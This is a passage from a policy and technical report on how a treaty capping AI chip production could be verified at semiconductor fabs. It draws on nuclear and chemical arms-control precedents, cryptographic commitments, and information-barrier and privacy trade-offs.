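The safest places to count are the two ends of the production line, before the fab has done anything secret to a wafer and after the wafer has left. But the further apart the counters are, the more a host can do between them. The table compares the main options, all of which are proposals or illustrations because no treaty has put a counter in a fab.

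| Where | What a monitor would count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site gates, inbound | Blank wafers | Wafers stockpiled earlier; whether a wafer became a product, a test piece or scrap |
| Automated wafer transport | Boxes of wafers passing a point on the track | Boxes that staff carry by hand; empty slots in a box |
| Lithography tools | Exposures | How many wafers they represent; work on undeclared machines |
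| Power supply | Electricity that a tool or building uses | What the tool was making |
| Site gates, outbound | Finished wafers | Product type and yield; dies that staff cut on site and carry out separately |
| Packaging plant | Packaged chips | Dies that never arrive; undeclared packaging plants |

Blank wafers contain no secret information, and every chip is made on one, so the number entering a fab limits its output. This limit is fairly loose because fabs also use blanks as test pieces, some of which they can polish and reuse. A host could declare a wafer as a test piece and then sell the chips made on it.

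Counting packaged chips comes closest to counting what a treaty would limit, but the count begins only when dies reach a declared packaging plant, and dies are easy to divert on the way. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, for example, 10,000 dies fit on 167 wafers. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that typically hold 25, so all 10,000 dies would fit in seven carriers.

A power meter is the easiest of these for a host to accept, because it attaches to a cable and never touches a wafer. It is also the least informative. A fab's fans, pumps and chillers run day and night, so a few hundred extra wafers would barely change the building's consumption. A meter on a single machine might show when the machine was working, but not what it was printing.

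The parties would also have to agree where the fab ends. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, report that a "wafer bridge" joins two of SMIC's fabs. An automated overhead track can carry wafers between the buildings, which makes them "effectively one fab" for production, but American export rules treat them as two. One building makes advanced logic for AI chips and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it. The other officially runs only older processes, so it can import many tools that its neighbour can't. Patel and colleagues infer from the track and the incentive to use it that wafers cross for a forbidden purpose, but they offer no record of this happening.

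If inspectors put counters only on the gates and lithography machines of the listed building, the host could send half-finished wafers over the bridge for some of their exposures and bring them back, making the exposure count too low. It could also finish the wafers next door and ship them from the neighbour's gate. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to draw one boundary around both buildings or treat the bridge as another gate with its own counter. Patel and colleagues also describe an unlisted company building its cleanroom across the street from a listed chipmaker. A van could carry wafers between the two, and a boundary based on company names would miss those transfers.

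### Missiles at Votkinsk

American inspectors had a much clearer boundary at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile plant with one railway line, one road and no other exit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 missile, which the plant had assembled, but allowed the SS-25, which it continued to assemble. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans could monitor the exits around the clock and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant.

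The two governments set out the procedures in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. Infrared sensors measured each vehicle as it left. Railcars and truck cargo sections shorter than 14 metres could leave without further inspection. The Soviets opened anything longer for the inspectors to look inside. If the Soviets had declared that the vehicle held a missile, the inspectors measured the missile's canister and X-rayed part of it with CargoScan.

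The memorandum limited the X-ray image to 339 centimetres of the missile's length, which covered the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage plus small margins. It also excluded a band extending 69.5 centimetres above and below the missile's centre line. The inspectors could still see where the casing began to curve at each end, and therefore how long the stage was.

Both sides enforced these limits. The Soviets put markers on the railcar to show where the beam should go on and off, and they could add shielding of their own. They placed small radiation detectors on the outside of the car, and both sides read them after each scan. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image and start again. The inspectors could not switch the machine on, even for a test, without telling the Soviets first. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed the paper copies of each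 image.

Unlike an attribute instrument, which collects secret data and then hides it, CargoScan never collected the secret part of the image. Fab designers could take the same approach. For example, a light beam across the wafer track could count passing carriers without recording an image.

The memorandum also protected production. If CargoScan broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the missile left without a scan, unless the Soviets had caused the fault or the fault was beyond anyone's control. A fab owner would want a similar rule, which would make the inspectors' count somewhat less accurate. A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month (an illustrative figure) produces about 110 every four hours.

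The inspectors could also choose eight missiles a year and have their canisters opened. Spot checks on this scale are more useful for deterring cheating than for measuring it. In a hypothetical year when the plant shipped 80 missiles, ten of them banned, eight random openings would have had a 67 percent chance of finding at least one banned missile.

The Soviets had equivalent rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, though without an X-ray machine. Inspectors had one opportunity to measure each type of vehicle that carried explosives such as nitroglycerin, and after that those trucks could leave without stopping. Fabs use toxic and flammable gases, so their owners would probably ask for similar exemptions.

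The worst dispute at Votkinsk concerned CargoScan. The treaty had been in force since June 1988, but according to FAS, Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures before the machine could be used. In late February 1990 they raised objections about X-ray safety, joint procedures and the magnetic tape that stored the system's data. On 1 March a missile came out of the plant, and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviets replied that the machine was not yet approved for use, and both sides agreed to hold the railcar in a building at the gate.

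According to FAS, the Soviets took the railcar away on 9 March. They opened the canister so the inspectors could look inside, but two more missiles left the same day without a scan. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out changes to the procedures. CargoScan was in use by the end of March. Lifflander (2015), in The Moscow Times, calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

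The inspectors could still check missiles in other ways during the weeks of the quarrel. A fab monitor with a single instrument would have no such fallback. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, but satellites and inspections elsewhere also contributed to that record, so we can't tell from it how much the portal helped.

This precedent is hard to apply to fabs mainly because wafers and chips are so small. The inspectors at Votkinsk could let every vehicle under 14 metres pass because the missile they were looking for, the SS-20, would not fit inside one. No size threshold would work at a fab, since a box of finished wafers fits in the boot of a car and a useful number of bare dies fits in a briefcase. Inspectors would have to search or scan almost everything that left, including what employees carried.

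### Uranium at three Russian plants

The United States agreed in 1993 to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia was to dilute it into reactor fuel first, and the Americans wanted to confirm that the fuel came from weapons-grade material. At three plants, two streams of uranium gas met at a T-shaped pipe junction. One contained about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and the other about 1.5 percent. The mixture left at about 4 percent.

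American engineers fitted instruments to all three pipes. Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues (2005), in *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor and Its Implementation*, describe how the flow monitor worked from outside the pipe. Neutron sources surround the pipe behind a shutter that opens and closes. When the shutter is open, neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the gas carries the radioactive fragments downstream to gamma-ray detectors. The delay between the shutter's movement and the signal gives the speed of the gas, and the strength of the signal gives the concentration of uranium-235:

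flow of uranium-235 = speed of the gas × uranium-235 per metre of pipe

If the gas moves at 0.1 metres a second and each metre of pipe holds 4.5 grams of uranium-235, which fits the design range for the Russian plant at Seversk, then 0.45 grams of uranium-235 flow past each second, or about 39 kilograms a day.

The monitor could also trace the weapons-grade gas through the junction. The shutter on the pipe carrying that gas cycled for ten minutes, then stayed closed for ten. If the gamma rays in the outgoing pipe rose and fell on the same schedule, the weapons-grade gas must have been flowing into the mixture. At Seversk, the system reported this with 65 to 99 percent confidence.

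The Americans therefore received figures for enrichment and flow in each pipe, but the wider arrangement still kept a lot from them. *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that the Americans had the right to monitor only the uranium's concentration of uranium-235. They also had no access to the plants where Russia dismantled its warheads. The Russian accounting documents they reviewed contained some sensitive commercial information but nothing classified.

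Americans could normally visit a plant up to six times a year for up to five days each, so visits alone would have covered at most about a month of its work. An instrument that ran unattended could cover the other 11 months. The plant at Novouralsk was an exception, with a permanent American office from 1996.

The Russians were slow to accept these instruments. In October 1996 they agreed to continuous monitors and other new measures in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. The first set, at Novouralsk, arrived two years late. Uckan and colleagues say it had been operating since February 1999, but GAO reported in September 1999 that it had not yet entered routine operation. The second plant's monitors started in 2003. The equipment for Seversk went through a 30-day Russian security inspection, and a Russian commission approved it for use in February 2005, 12 years after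 the original agreement.

GAO found that about a third of the fuel shipped between 1995 and 1998 had left Russia before any monitoring was in place at the plants concerned. The US government had accepted this because it wanted the material out of Russia quickly. Parties to a treaty capping AI chips would have less reason to accept such a delay, because chips that left a fab before monitoring began would add to the stock that the treaty was meant to limit.

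The specification for the flow monitors at Seversk allowed an error of 25 percent in the flow of uranium-235. Their readings were within 9 percent of the plant's own figures on all three pipes, and within 2 percent on two of them, though agreement with the host's figures is weak evidence if the host might cheat. A large error was acceptable because the buyer received the fuel and knew how much had arrived, so the monitors only had to show where it came from. A monitoring party that never takes delivery of the chips has no such total to check against, and a 25 percent error in a count of 20,000 wafers would be 5,000 wafers.

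### The fab's own records

A fab already counts its wafers far more carefully than any inspector could, because a wafer that goes to the wrong machine is usually ruined. SEMI publishes standards that let tools from different makers report to the same factory software. The E87 standard covers how a tool identifies a wafer carrier and checks which slots hold wafers. E90 covers how a tool reports the location of each wafer inside it, and E142 covers maps of data about every die on a wafer.

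Many chips also carry their own electronic ID. Cankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that this ID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. The fab burns it into one-time fuses during wafer testing, before packaging. An inspector can read it through the circuit board's test pins without opening the package. Someone could corrupt the ID by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require rebuilding part of the circuit with specialised equipment.

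Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC almost certainly keeps an archive of these identifiers, though TSMC has not disclosed one. If so, the count that a treaty needs already exists. But the host controls these records and can edit them, and anyone who reads them in full learns the process flow and the yield.

### Proving a total without opening the records

Cryptography can help with both problems. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one digit of the data changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same string. A commitment uses this to fix a record without revealing it:

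commitment = hash(random number, record)

The host publishes the commitment and keeps the record and the random number secret. If it later reveals both, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the record is the original. Without the random number, an inspector could hash all 26 possible counts and see which one matched, because a carrier holds between 0 and 25 wafers.

Cankaya proposes that TSMC commit to its archive as soon as possible, so that nobody can quietly delete records of smuggled chips later. The company would build a Merkle tree by hashing the chip identifiers in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one string, the root, remained. Only the root needs to be public. To prove that one chip is among a million, the company would reveal about 20 intermediate hashes and none of the other identifiers. Cankaya suggests adding chips in batches of undisclosed size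 so that the published roots do not reveal production volumes.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents a fuller protocol, with open-source code, for tracking warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", and whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles it, its owner writes a new entry with the time, location, operation and other details. The owner commits to each field separately, combines the commitments in a Merkle tree and sends the root to the other country. Each entry also contains the root of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain.

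With every root, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that the new entry follows the treaty's rules without revealing anything else about it. For example, the proof can show that a journey took a plausible time or that dismantlement happened at a designated site. If a blizzard delays a train, the owner can't produce the normal proof and must flag an exception and explain it. At agreed intervals, the other country can pick entries and ask the owner to open particular fields.

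Neither the United States nor Russia trusts a hash function chosen by the other, so Perry and Zhukov's protocol runs an American function and a Russian one on the same data and joins the outputs. A cheat would have to break both functions. An agreement between the United States and China could pair an American function with a Chinese one in the same way.

A fab version would have to prove a total, whereas the warhead protocol hides even the number of warheads. For example, the host could commit to a record of the wafer count in every carrier of finished wafers. At the end of the month, it would send a zero-knowledge proof that the counts in the committed records add up to 20,000. The inspectors would learn the total but not the contents of any carrier. The host could also add empty records so that the number of commitments wouldn't reveal the number of carriers.

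The workload would also be much larger. Perry and Zhukov designed their protocol for several updates a day. A fab that finished 20,000 wafers a month would fill 800 carriers, and if the host made an entry for each carrier at each of 1,000 process steps, it would have to prove about 27,000 entries a day. Committing only at a few points, such as the start of production, the final test and the gate, would take far less work and keep the process flow out of the records.

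Commitments can't show that the original entry was true. If the host leaves a carrier out of its records, every hash and proof will still be valid, but the total will be wrong. Perry and Zhukov accept that any such system depends on accurate underlying data. They argue that nuclear states keep their warhead databases accurate for their own sake, because a false entry could lead to a lost weapon, and that foreign satellites might expose a discrepancy. The argument is weaker for chips. A fab needs accurate records to run its machines, but it could keep a second, private database for some of its carriers without risking a catastrophe.

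Cankaya considers a fraudulent original record a "somewhat contrived" threat, because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it. This reasoning is plausible for chips TSMC has already made, but a host would have an obvious reason to falsify new entries once a treaty limited production.

Physical spot checks would test the entries directly. Inspectors could stop a random carrier on the track and ask the host to show that its record was among the commitments. If one carrier in ten were missing from the records, 30 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one:

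1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

This works only if the inspectors can reach every carrier. They could also read the identifiers of chips in declared data centres and ask for the matching records, although a host would presumably send its unrecorded chips elsewhere.

### Narrowing the gap with a second count

An independent count would test the records as a whole. Take an illustrative fab where counters on the most advanced lithography machines log 400,000 exposures in a month. The host declares 20,000 wafers, which implies 20 exposures per wafer on those machines. The true number is secret, but the parties have agreed that it lies between 18 and 22. The calculation is simple:

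wafers = exposures ÷ exposures per wafer

The fab made about 18,200 wafers if each needed 22 exposures, or about 22,200 if each needed 18. The declared 20,000 is consistent with the count, but so is any other figure in that range. A host that needed only 18 exposures per wafer could make 22,200 wafers, declare 20,000 and hide about 2,200. At 60 large dies per wafer, that is about 133,000 dies before yield losses, or 1.6 million over a year, which is as many logic dies as Huawei hopes to obtain in 2026.

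A more accurate exposure counter would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the number of exposures per wafer, which is secret. If inspectors know that number only to within 10 percent, they know the number of wafers only to within about 10 percent. The smaller violation in Baker's cost estimate, 10,000 chips, takes about 333 wafers if half of the dies work, or 0.14 percent of a year's declared production. To detect this from exposures alone, the inspectors would have to know the average number of exposures per wafer to within about 0.03. Fabs sometimes strip a faulty pattern and print it again, and that alone could change the average by more than 0.03.

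Suppose a counter at the gate also records 21,000 blank wafers entering in the month, and the host says that 20,000 became products and 1,000 were test pieces or scrap. Unless the fab drew on older stock, it can't have finished more than 21,000 wafers, so the most it could hide falls from 2,200 wafers to 1,000, which could hold 60,000 dies. If the host also hands over its discarded wafers and the inspectors count 950, only 50 remain unexplained, which could hold 3,000 dies.

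IAEA inspectors check states' accounts of nuclear material in much the same way. In a fab, the balance would be:

finished wafers = blanks in − discarded wafers out − growth in unfinished stock

The unfinished stock is the hardest of these to count. If each wafer spends three months in production, about 60,000 are inside the fab at any time, and a 1 percent counting error is 600 wafers. That is a large error for one month but only 0.25 percent of a year's production. Because the error does not accumulate, annual totals would be more reliable than monthly ones. But 600 wafers is still more than the 333 needed for Baker's smaller violation, so the inspectors would need a better stock count, perhaps from the carrier records backed by spot checks.

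A second count helps most when no single trick defeats both counters. An undeclared lithography machine would escape the exposure counters, but its wafers would still have to pass the gate counter. Wafers that arrived over an unmonitored bridge would escape the gate counter but would add to the exposure count if the host printed them on declared machines. A host with both the bridge and the extra machine could evade both counters.

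The inspectors should not see both totals, however. If the exposure counters showed 400,000 and a counter at the exit showed 20,000 finished wafers, they could work out that the process uses 20 exposures per wafer. An information barrier could compare the counts internally and show only whether both were consistent with the declaration.

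## What the agreed outputs still reveal

An information barrier can work as designed and still reveal secrets. Even if a fab monitor leaks no radio signals and nobody tampers with it, an inspector who sees the exposure and wafer totals can calculate the average number of exposures per wafer. More shielding would not help, because the host agreed to display both totals.

This is inference rather than leakage, in which data escape by an unauthorised route such as a power cable. Barriers exist to stop leakage, but the only protection against inference is to change the outputs or release them less precisely or less often.

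Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, write the condition for a barrier that allows no inference at all:

P(secret, given the output) = P(secret)

Seeing the output must not change an inspector's estimate of the secret. This holds only if the output is statistically independent of the secret, which is rarely true when an instrument derives the output from secret data. Reinhardt and colleagues call this the central dilemma of barrier design.

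In their simulated example, a permitted item contains caesium-137 plus either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. The instrument counts gamma rays in one energy band and shows a "Valid" light if the count falls within a set range. The isotope's identity is at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. With a wide range, the light could reveal nearly 0.8 bits of it. For instance, an inspector who already knew that the container held either a genuine cobalt item or a particular yttrium fake could work out the isotope from the light alone. The host can't know what the inspector already knows, so the calculation assumes the worst case.

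A narrow range leaked very little about the isotope and still gave the inspector reasonable evidence that the item was genuine. But based on the count rates in the example, a genuine item would fail this test at least four times in ten. Using two separate ranges, one around each genuine item, leaked a lot at every setting. Reinhardt and colleagues caution that these results depend on the detector and the items, so a fab could use the same method but couldn't rely on these numbers.

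Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, split what an inspector learns into two parts:

average learning = natural learning + corrective learning

Natural learning is what the output would add for someone who already had accurate statistics about the host's items. The host can calculate this amount without knowing anything about the inspector, and the average leak is at least this large. Corrective learning comes from replacing mistaken beliefs, and it has no general upper limit. If a rival state believed an outside estimate that a fab's yield was 20 percent, and the monitor's totals implied 75 percent, most of what the state learned would be corrective.

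### Three inferences from harmless-looking numbers

The fab figures in this section are illustrative. For the fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month, the division gave 20 exposures per wafer on the most advanced lithography machines. That number helps a rival work out how many layers need those machines and whether the fab prints some of them in several passes.

Making two products on the same line does not hide the number for long. Suppose that the fab finishes 15,000 wafers of product A and 5,000 of product B in one month, then 5,000 of A and 15,000 of B in the next, and the exposure totals are 420,000 and 460,000. If inspectors know the split, they have two equations with two unknowns:

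15,000a + 5,000b = 420,000

5,000a + 15,000b = 460,000

The solution is 20 exposures for each wafer of A and 24 for each wafer of B. In practice, wafers spend about three months in production, so one month's exposures don't exactly match that month's finished wafers, but the error shrinks as reports accumulate.

Dividing the number of good chips by the number of dies made also gives the fab's yield. If each of the 20,000 wafers holds 60 dies, the fab made 1.2 million dies. If 900,000 good chips reach customers, the yield is 75 percent, assuming packaging ruins none. The number of dies on a wafer is easy to estimate, because anyone who buys a chip can measure its area.

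A rival can go further with a common approximation that treats defects as scattered at random:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)

For a die of 8 square centimetres, a yield of 75 percent implies about 0.036 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre on the same process would then have a yield of about 96 percent. The rival could therefore have used the yield of one customer's AI chip to estimate the yield of every other customer's product. These estimates would be somewhat too high if the AI chip's designers switched off faulty sections so that the affected dies still passed, as designers often do.

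Chipmakers have objected to giving such figures even to a friendly government offering them money. Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* reports that the US Commerce Department asked subsidy applicants for their projected capacity by wafer type, utilisation rate and expected yield. South Korean companies considered this a threat to their trade secrets.

A yes-or-no output can be just as revealing if the inspector can choose the question. Suppose the host wants to hide how many carriers of finished wafers left the fab last month, and everyone knows the number was between 1 and 1,024. The monitor reports whether the number is more than T, for each T the inspector picks. The true number is 800.

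The inspector asks whether the number is above 512, and the answer is yes. The answers for 768, 896, 832 and 800 are yes, no, no and no, so the number is from 769 to 800. The answers for 784, 792, 796, 798 and 799 are all yes, which leaves only 800. Each answer halves the possibilities, so ten answers are always enough to identify one number among 1,024 (2¹⁰).

Fixing the threshold stops this search, but an inspector can still learn from noise by repeating the test. If an item passes 84 of 100 tests at the same threshold, its true value is probably about one standard error above that threshold. Macdonald and Kemp show that an inspector usually learns less from each repeated measurement, but the total learned keeps growing on average. An exact wafer count has no noise, so asking the same question twice would reveal nothing new.

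### What frequent reports add

A series of reports shows changes as well as levels. In this invented example, the figures in each row refer to the same wafers, and a rival has calculated the last two columns from the other three:

| Month | Exposures | Finished wafers | Good chips | Exposures per wafer | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 400,000 | 20,000 | 900,000 | 20 | 75% |
| February | 300,000 | 15,000 | 675,000 | 20 | 75% |
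| March | 360,000 | 20,000 | 960,000 | 18 | 80% |

In February the fab lost a quarter of its output, but its process stayed the same, so something probably broke down. Daily figures would show when the breakdown happened and how long the repair took. In March the engineers removed two exposures from the process and yield rose by five points. A rival that saw this would know the change was possible and roughly how much it helped, which could save it some failed experiments.

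Production ramps, the months in which a fab brings a new process up to full volume, would be even easier to follow. Companies publish some of this information themselves. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a chart, released by TSMC, that tracks defects on several processes from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. The newest process had fewer defects than its predecessors at the same stage. But TSMC chose when to release the chart, whereas a monitor would report results in bad quarters too.

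### Limits on the outputs, and what they cost

If the barrier divided exposures by wafers and showed only whether the result lay within an agreed range, a host could hide extra wafers inside the range. The negotiations could also leak information, because a host that agrees to a range of 18 to 22 exposures per wafer has told its rival roughly that the figure is 20. To avoid this, the host could insist on a range wide enough for any comparable process, say 15 to 30. But 400,000 exposures would then be consistent with anything from 13,300 to 26,700 wafers, making the check nearly useless.

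The parties could write the thresholds into the treaty and store them in memory that nobody can rewrite. This would prevent an inspector from adjusting them to search for the true value, but the host would know the exact thresholds and could stay just below them. If the fab changes its process for honest reasons, the old thresholds may produce false alarms until the parties negotiate new ones.

Rounding is the remedy with the best mathematics behind it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, studied how to publish data while hiding a summary figure such as an average. They measured privacy as the chance that the best possible guesser gets within a chosen distance of the secret, and proved how much distortion any method must accept to keep that chance low. For a single published number, their bound reduces to:

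largest error > (⌈1/T⌉ − 1) × ε

Here T is the highest acceptable chance of a correct guess, ε is how close a guess must be to count as correct, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the host wants a rival to have no more than a one-in-ten chance of guessing its monthly output to within 250 wafers, the published figure must sometimes be wrong by more than 9 × 250, or 2,250 wafers. Reporting in bands of 5,000 wafers achieves this with a largest error of 2,500, close to the minimum, provided that the rival has no reason to think one part of the band more likely than another.

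Rounding this coarsely can hide a lot of undeclared production. A fab in the band from 17,500 to 22,500 could declare 18,000 wafers a month and make 22,000 without changing the monitor's output. At 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 75 percent, the extra 4,000 wafers hold 180,000 good chips. Rounding also briefly fails to hide the fab's output when it crosses the edge of a band, such as 22,500, because everyone then knows that it has just passed that number.

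Statistical agencies often add random noise instead. Differential privacy, the best-known version, guarantees that adding or removing any one record barely changes the odds of any published result. Lin and colleagues point out that this protects individual records but not averages, because noise that is as likely to be positive as negative leaves the expected average unchanged. So differential privacy would do little to hide a fab's yield.

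Noise could hide a single day of low output, but repeated reports make this harder. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) explains that each record affects many of the published totals, and that the error needed to protect a running count grows at least logarithmically with the number of reports. A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month makes about 670 a day, so noise that hid a one-day stoppage would have to be at least about that large. The smaller violation in Baker's cost estimate, 10,000 chips, would take only about 220 wafers at roughly 45 chips per wafer.

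Delaying the release of figures relies on secrets losing their value. Last year's yield matters less to a competitor once both companies have moved to newer processes. In the mathematical version of this idea in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024), a publisher can release more accurate counts by letting protection lapse faster. The drawback of delay is that chips keep leaving while the inspectors wait. If a host diverted 2 percent of 900,000 good chips a month, every three months of delay would let out another 54,000. The parties could delay the ordinary figures but require an immediate alarm if a total passed the treaty limit, though inspectors could then infer from the absence of an alarm that the total was within the limit.

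An annual total would hide a single bad month and most of the detail of a production ramp. It would also reduce the error from unfinished stock, so inspectors would lose less accuracy than they would with rounding, although they would get the result later. The periods must not overlap, because if the monitor published a new 12-month total every month, a rival could subtract one total from the next to find how each month differed from the same month a year earlier.

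The parties could also cap the number of questions. Three yes-or-no answers can narrow 1,024 equally likely values to no fewer than about 128 on average. The same cap also makes cheating harder to detect. If a host overproduces in one month of the year and inspectors may check only three months at random, they have a one-in-four chance of checking that month.

States have already accepted limits of this kind for the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large commercial uses but can also serve as weapons or weapon ingredients. A plant site reports its production of each one only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, within 90 days after the year ends. The inspectorate gives other member states some of the plant data on request, but not the ranges. Inspectors may make at most two routine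 visits to a site each year, each lasting no more than 24 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that collects American declarations, says that most of them need only production ranges and information about the site.

Inspectors can tolerate such wide ranges because their particular aim at these sites is to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group, and they can do that without knowing how much phosgene a plant sold. But a cap on AI chips limits a quantity, so a tenfold range would make it meaningless. The convention also requires each country to declare a national total for every Schedule 3 chemical, which partly hides a plant's figures if the country has many other plants. So few companies own the most advanced fabs that a national total for chips would often cover only one company.

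Some proposed agreements would rule out rounding the most important number, the count of good chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a regime that would track every new AI chip in its scope from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do the same. Because inspectors would know the exact count, the host would have to keep the number of wafers secret to protect its yield.

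### Luke's objection

In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (2010), Luke, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, argues against starting with general research into advanced information barriers, calling it "ill-fated and a waste of resources" in a footnote. Luke writes that a measurement needs a barrier only if a detailed risk analysis finds a clear way for it to leak sensitive information, and only if that leak would put the host at a political or technical disadvantage. Nobody can do this analysis without knowing which measurement a particular agreement requires. The same argument applies to starting with a research programme to build better barriers for every kind of fab data, which the list of remedies might suggest.

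AVNG, the Russian instrument Luke was writing about, does not fit this argument well, because it worked even though its designers skipped the analysis. The United States and Russia assumed from the start that its attributes were sensitive. Luke says it is unclear how the design would have turned out if they had not. The two governments could make that assumption because they already regarded the same plutonium data as secret. TSMC's chart and the Korean complaints suggest that chipmakers have no such agreement about what is secret.

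A first analysis of three possible outputs of a fab monitor might look like this. The judgements are illustrative, and a real fab owner might disagree with them.

| Output | What a rival could infer | Harm to the host | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI chips packaged each month | Sales volume; yield, if the rival knows the number of wafers | Moderate, and unavoidable if the treaty tracks every chip | No barrier |
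| Wafers finished each month | Stoppages and spare capacity; yield, if the rival knows the number of chips | Moderate alone, severe alongside the chip count | Keep the count inside the barrier, or release it in wide bands |
| Exposures on each lithography machine | Machine uptime; exposures per wafer, if the rival knows the number of wafers | Severe | Show only whether the total is consistent with the declaration |

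The analysis partly supports Luke, because one of the three outputs needs no barrier and engineers who set out to protect everything would have wasted effort on it. It also shows a gap in Luke's test, which considers the loss from a particular measurement of a specific attribute. The wafer count looks fairly harmless by that test and only becomes dangerous once the inspectors also have the chip count. A host therefore has to analyse all the outputs together, along with anything a rival can buy or look up.

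The monitoring party would probably never see this analysis. Luke notes that American experts would not have been allowed into Russia's discussions of what was sensitive, and Macdonald and Kemp expect a host to keep secret how much it values each piece of information. A host could therefore exaggerate the harm to get wider ranges, and the inspectors would have little evidence to dispute it.

The best argument for building tools in advance is that they take so long to develop. AVNG took more than seven years from contract to demonstration. Luke considers that much too long, and blames staff turnover, budgets and policymakers for some of the delay. At 900,000 chips a month, the illustrative fab would produce about 80 million chips in that time.

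Preparation may also affect whether there is a treaty. Harack and colleagues argue that new ways to verify missiles widened the political options late in the Cold War and eventually made the INF Treaty possible, and that research now could do the same for AI. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), which tests a barrier built from analogue circuits, expects states to demonstrate new methods first, then negotiate, then deploy them. Sandia National Laboratories similarly developed a flexible barrier for commercial equipment to be ready for future talks. But Sandia concedes, much as Luke complains, that the range of possible measurements is "nearly infinite" until it is known what a treaty will cover.

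Luke's argument is strongest for the parts of a monitor that depend on the agreement, such as thresholds, ranges and the list of outputs. For fabs, these are all undecided because the annex that would define them does not exist. The argument is weaker for parts that almost any agreement would need, such as a reliable wafer counter or an enclosure that shows tampering. Luke also allows each side to study the general problem alone before joint design begins.

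A fab owner could start that work now. It could take last year's production records, calculate what a proposed monitor would have shown, and give only those figures to a team of its own engineers who had not seen the records. If the team could estimate the yield to within a few percentage points, the owner would know that the outputs revealed too much.

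## Comparing an item with a trusted reference without revealing either

Checking an attribute requires a threshold that both sides can discuss, and that threshold can reveal information, as the agreed range of exposures per wafer did. Template matching needs no threshold of this kind. The parties measure an item they trust, store the measurement as a template, and check only whether each later item's measurement matches it.

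*On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) argues that templates suit warheads better than attributes do. Weapon designs vary so much that attribute ranges wide enough to cover them all would also admit objects that are not weapons. A template has to fit only one design, so the instrument can require a close match. The parties negotiate the method of comparison but keep the values secret, so the instrument can use properties that could not be stated in a treaty, such as the length of a plutonium component, which a detector could find by scanning along the container.

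The drawback of a template is that it has to be stored from one inspection to the next, whereas AVNG didn't need to keep any data after the power went off. The template is a secret record of a real weapon, so the host must keep it from the inspectors, and the inspectors must be sure that the host hasn't altered it. According to *Templating as a Chain of Custody Tool for Arms Control*, templates fell out of favour because they seemed intrusive and awkward to store, while attribute thresholds were easier to negotiate. The paper describes a larger role for templates in chain of custody, the unbroken record showing that nobody has swapped an item. This use is less demanding, because the template only has to show that an item is the one the inspectors saw last time.

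### CIVET and TRIS

By December 1988, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State had a report on CIVET, Sastre's *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*. A prototype followed in the early 1990s. It compared the gamma-ray peaks that a germanium detector picked up from different objects and showed which were identical.

*Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes how Brookhaven kept the computer simple enough to inspect. It has no operating system, and its only memory is on four removable cards. One holds the program, one is working memory, and one holds the template and stays under the host's control. The monitoring party supplies the fourth, a security card with a check value for each word of the program. If a word doesn't match its check value, the processor stops. The template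 can't be unscrambled without data that are also on the security card. NNSA describes this as encryption under two keys, which prevents either party from reading or changing the template without the other.

A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics studied the CIVET design with Brookhaven. According to their joint paper, CIVET is more open than two later American prototypes, which used commercial analysers containing many logic and memory chips that someone would have to check. The paper also lists ways to cheat. For example, a host could hide a small radioactive label on an object and write software that gave a false result whenever the detector registered the label.

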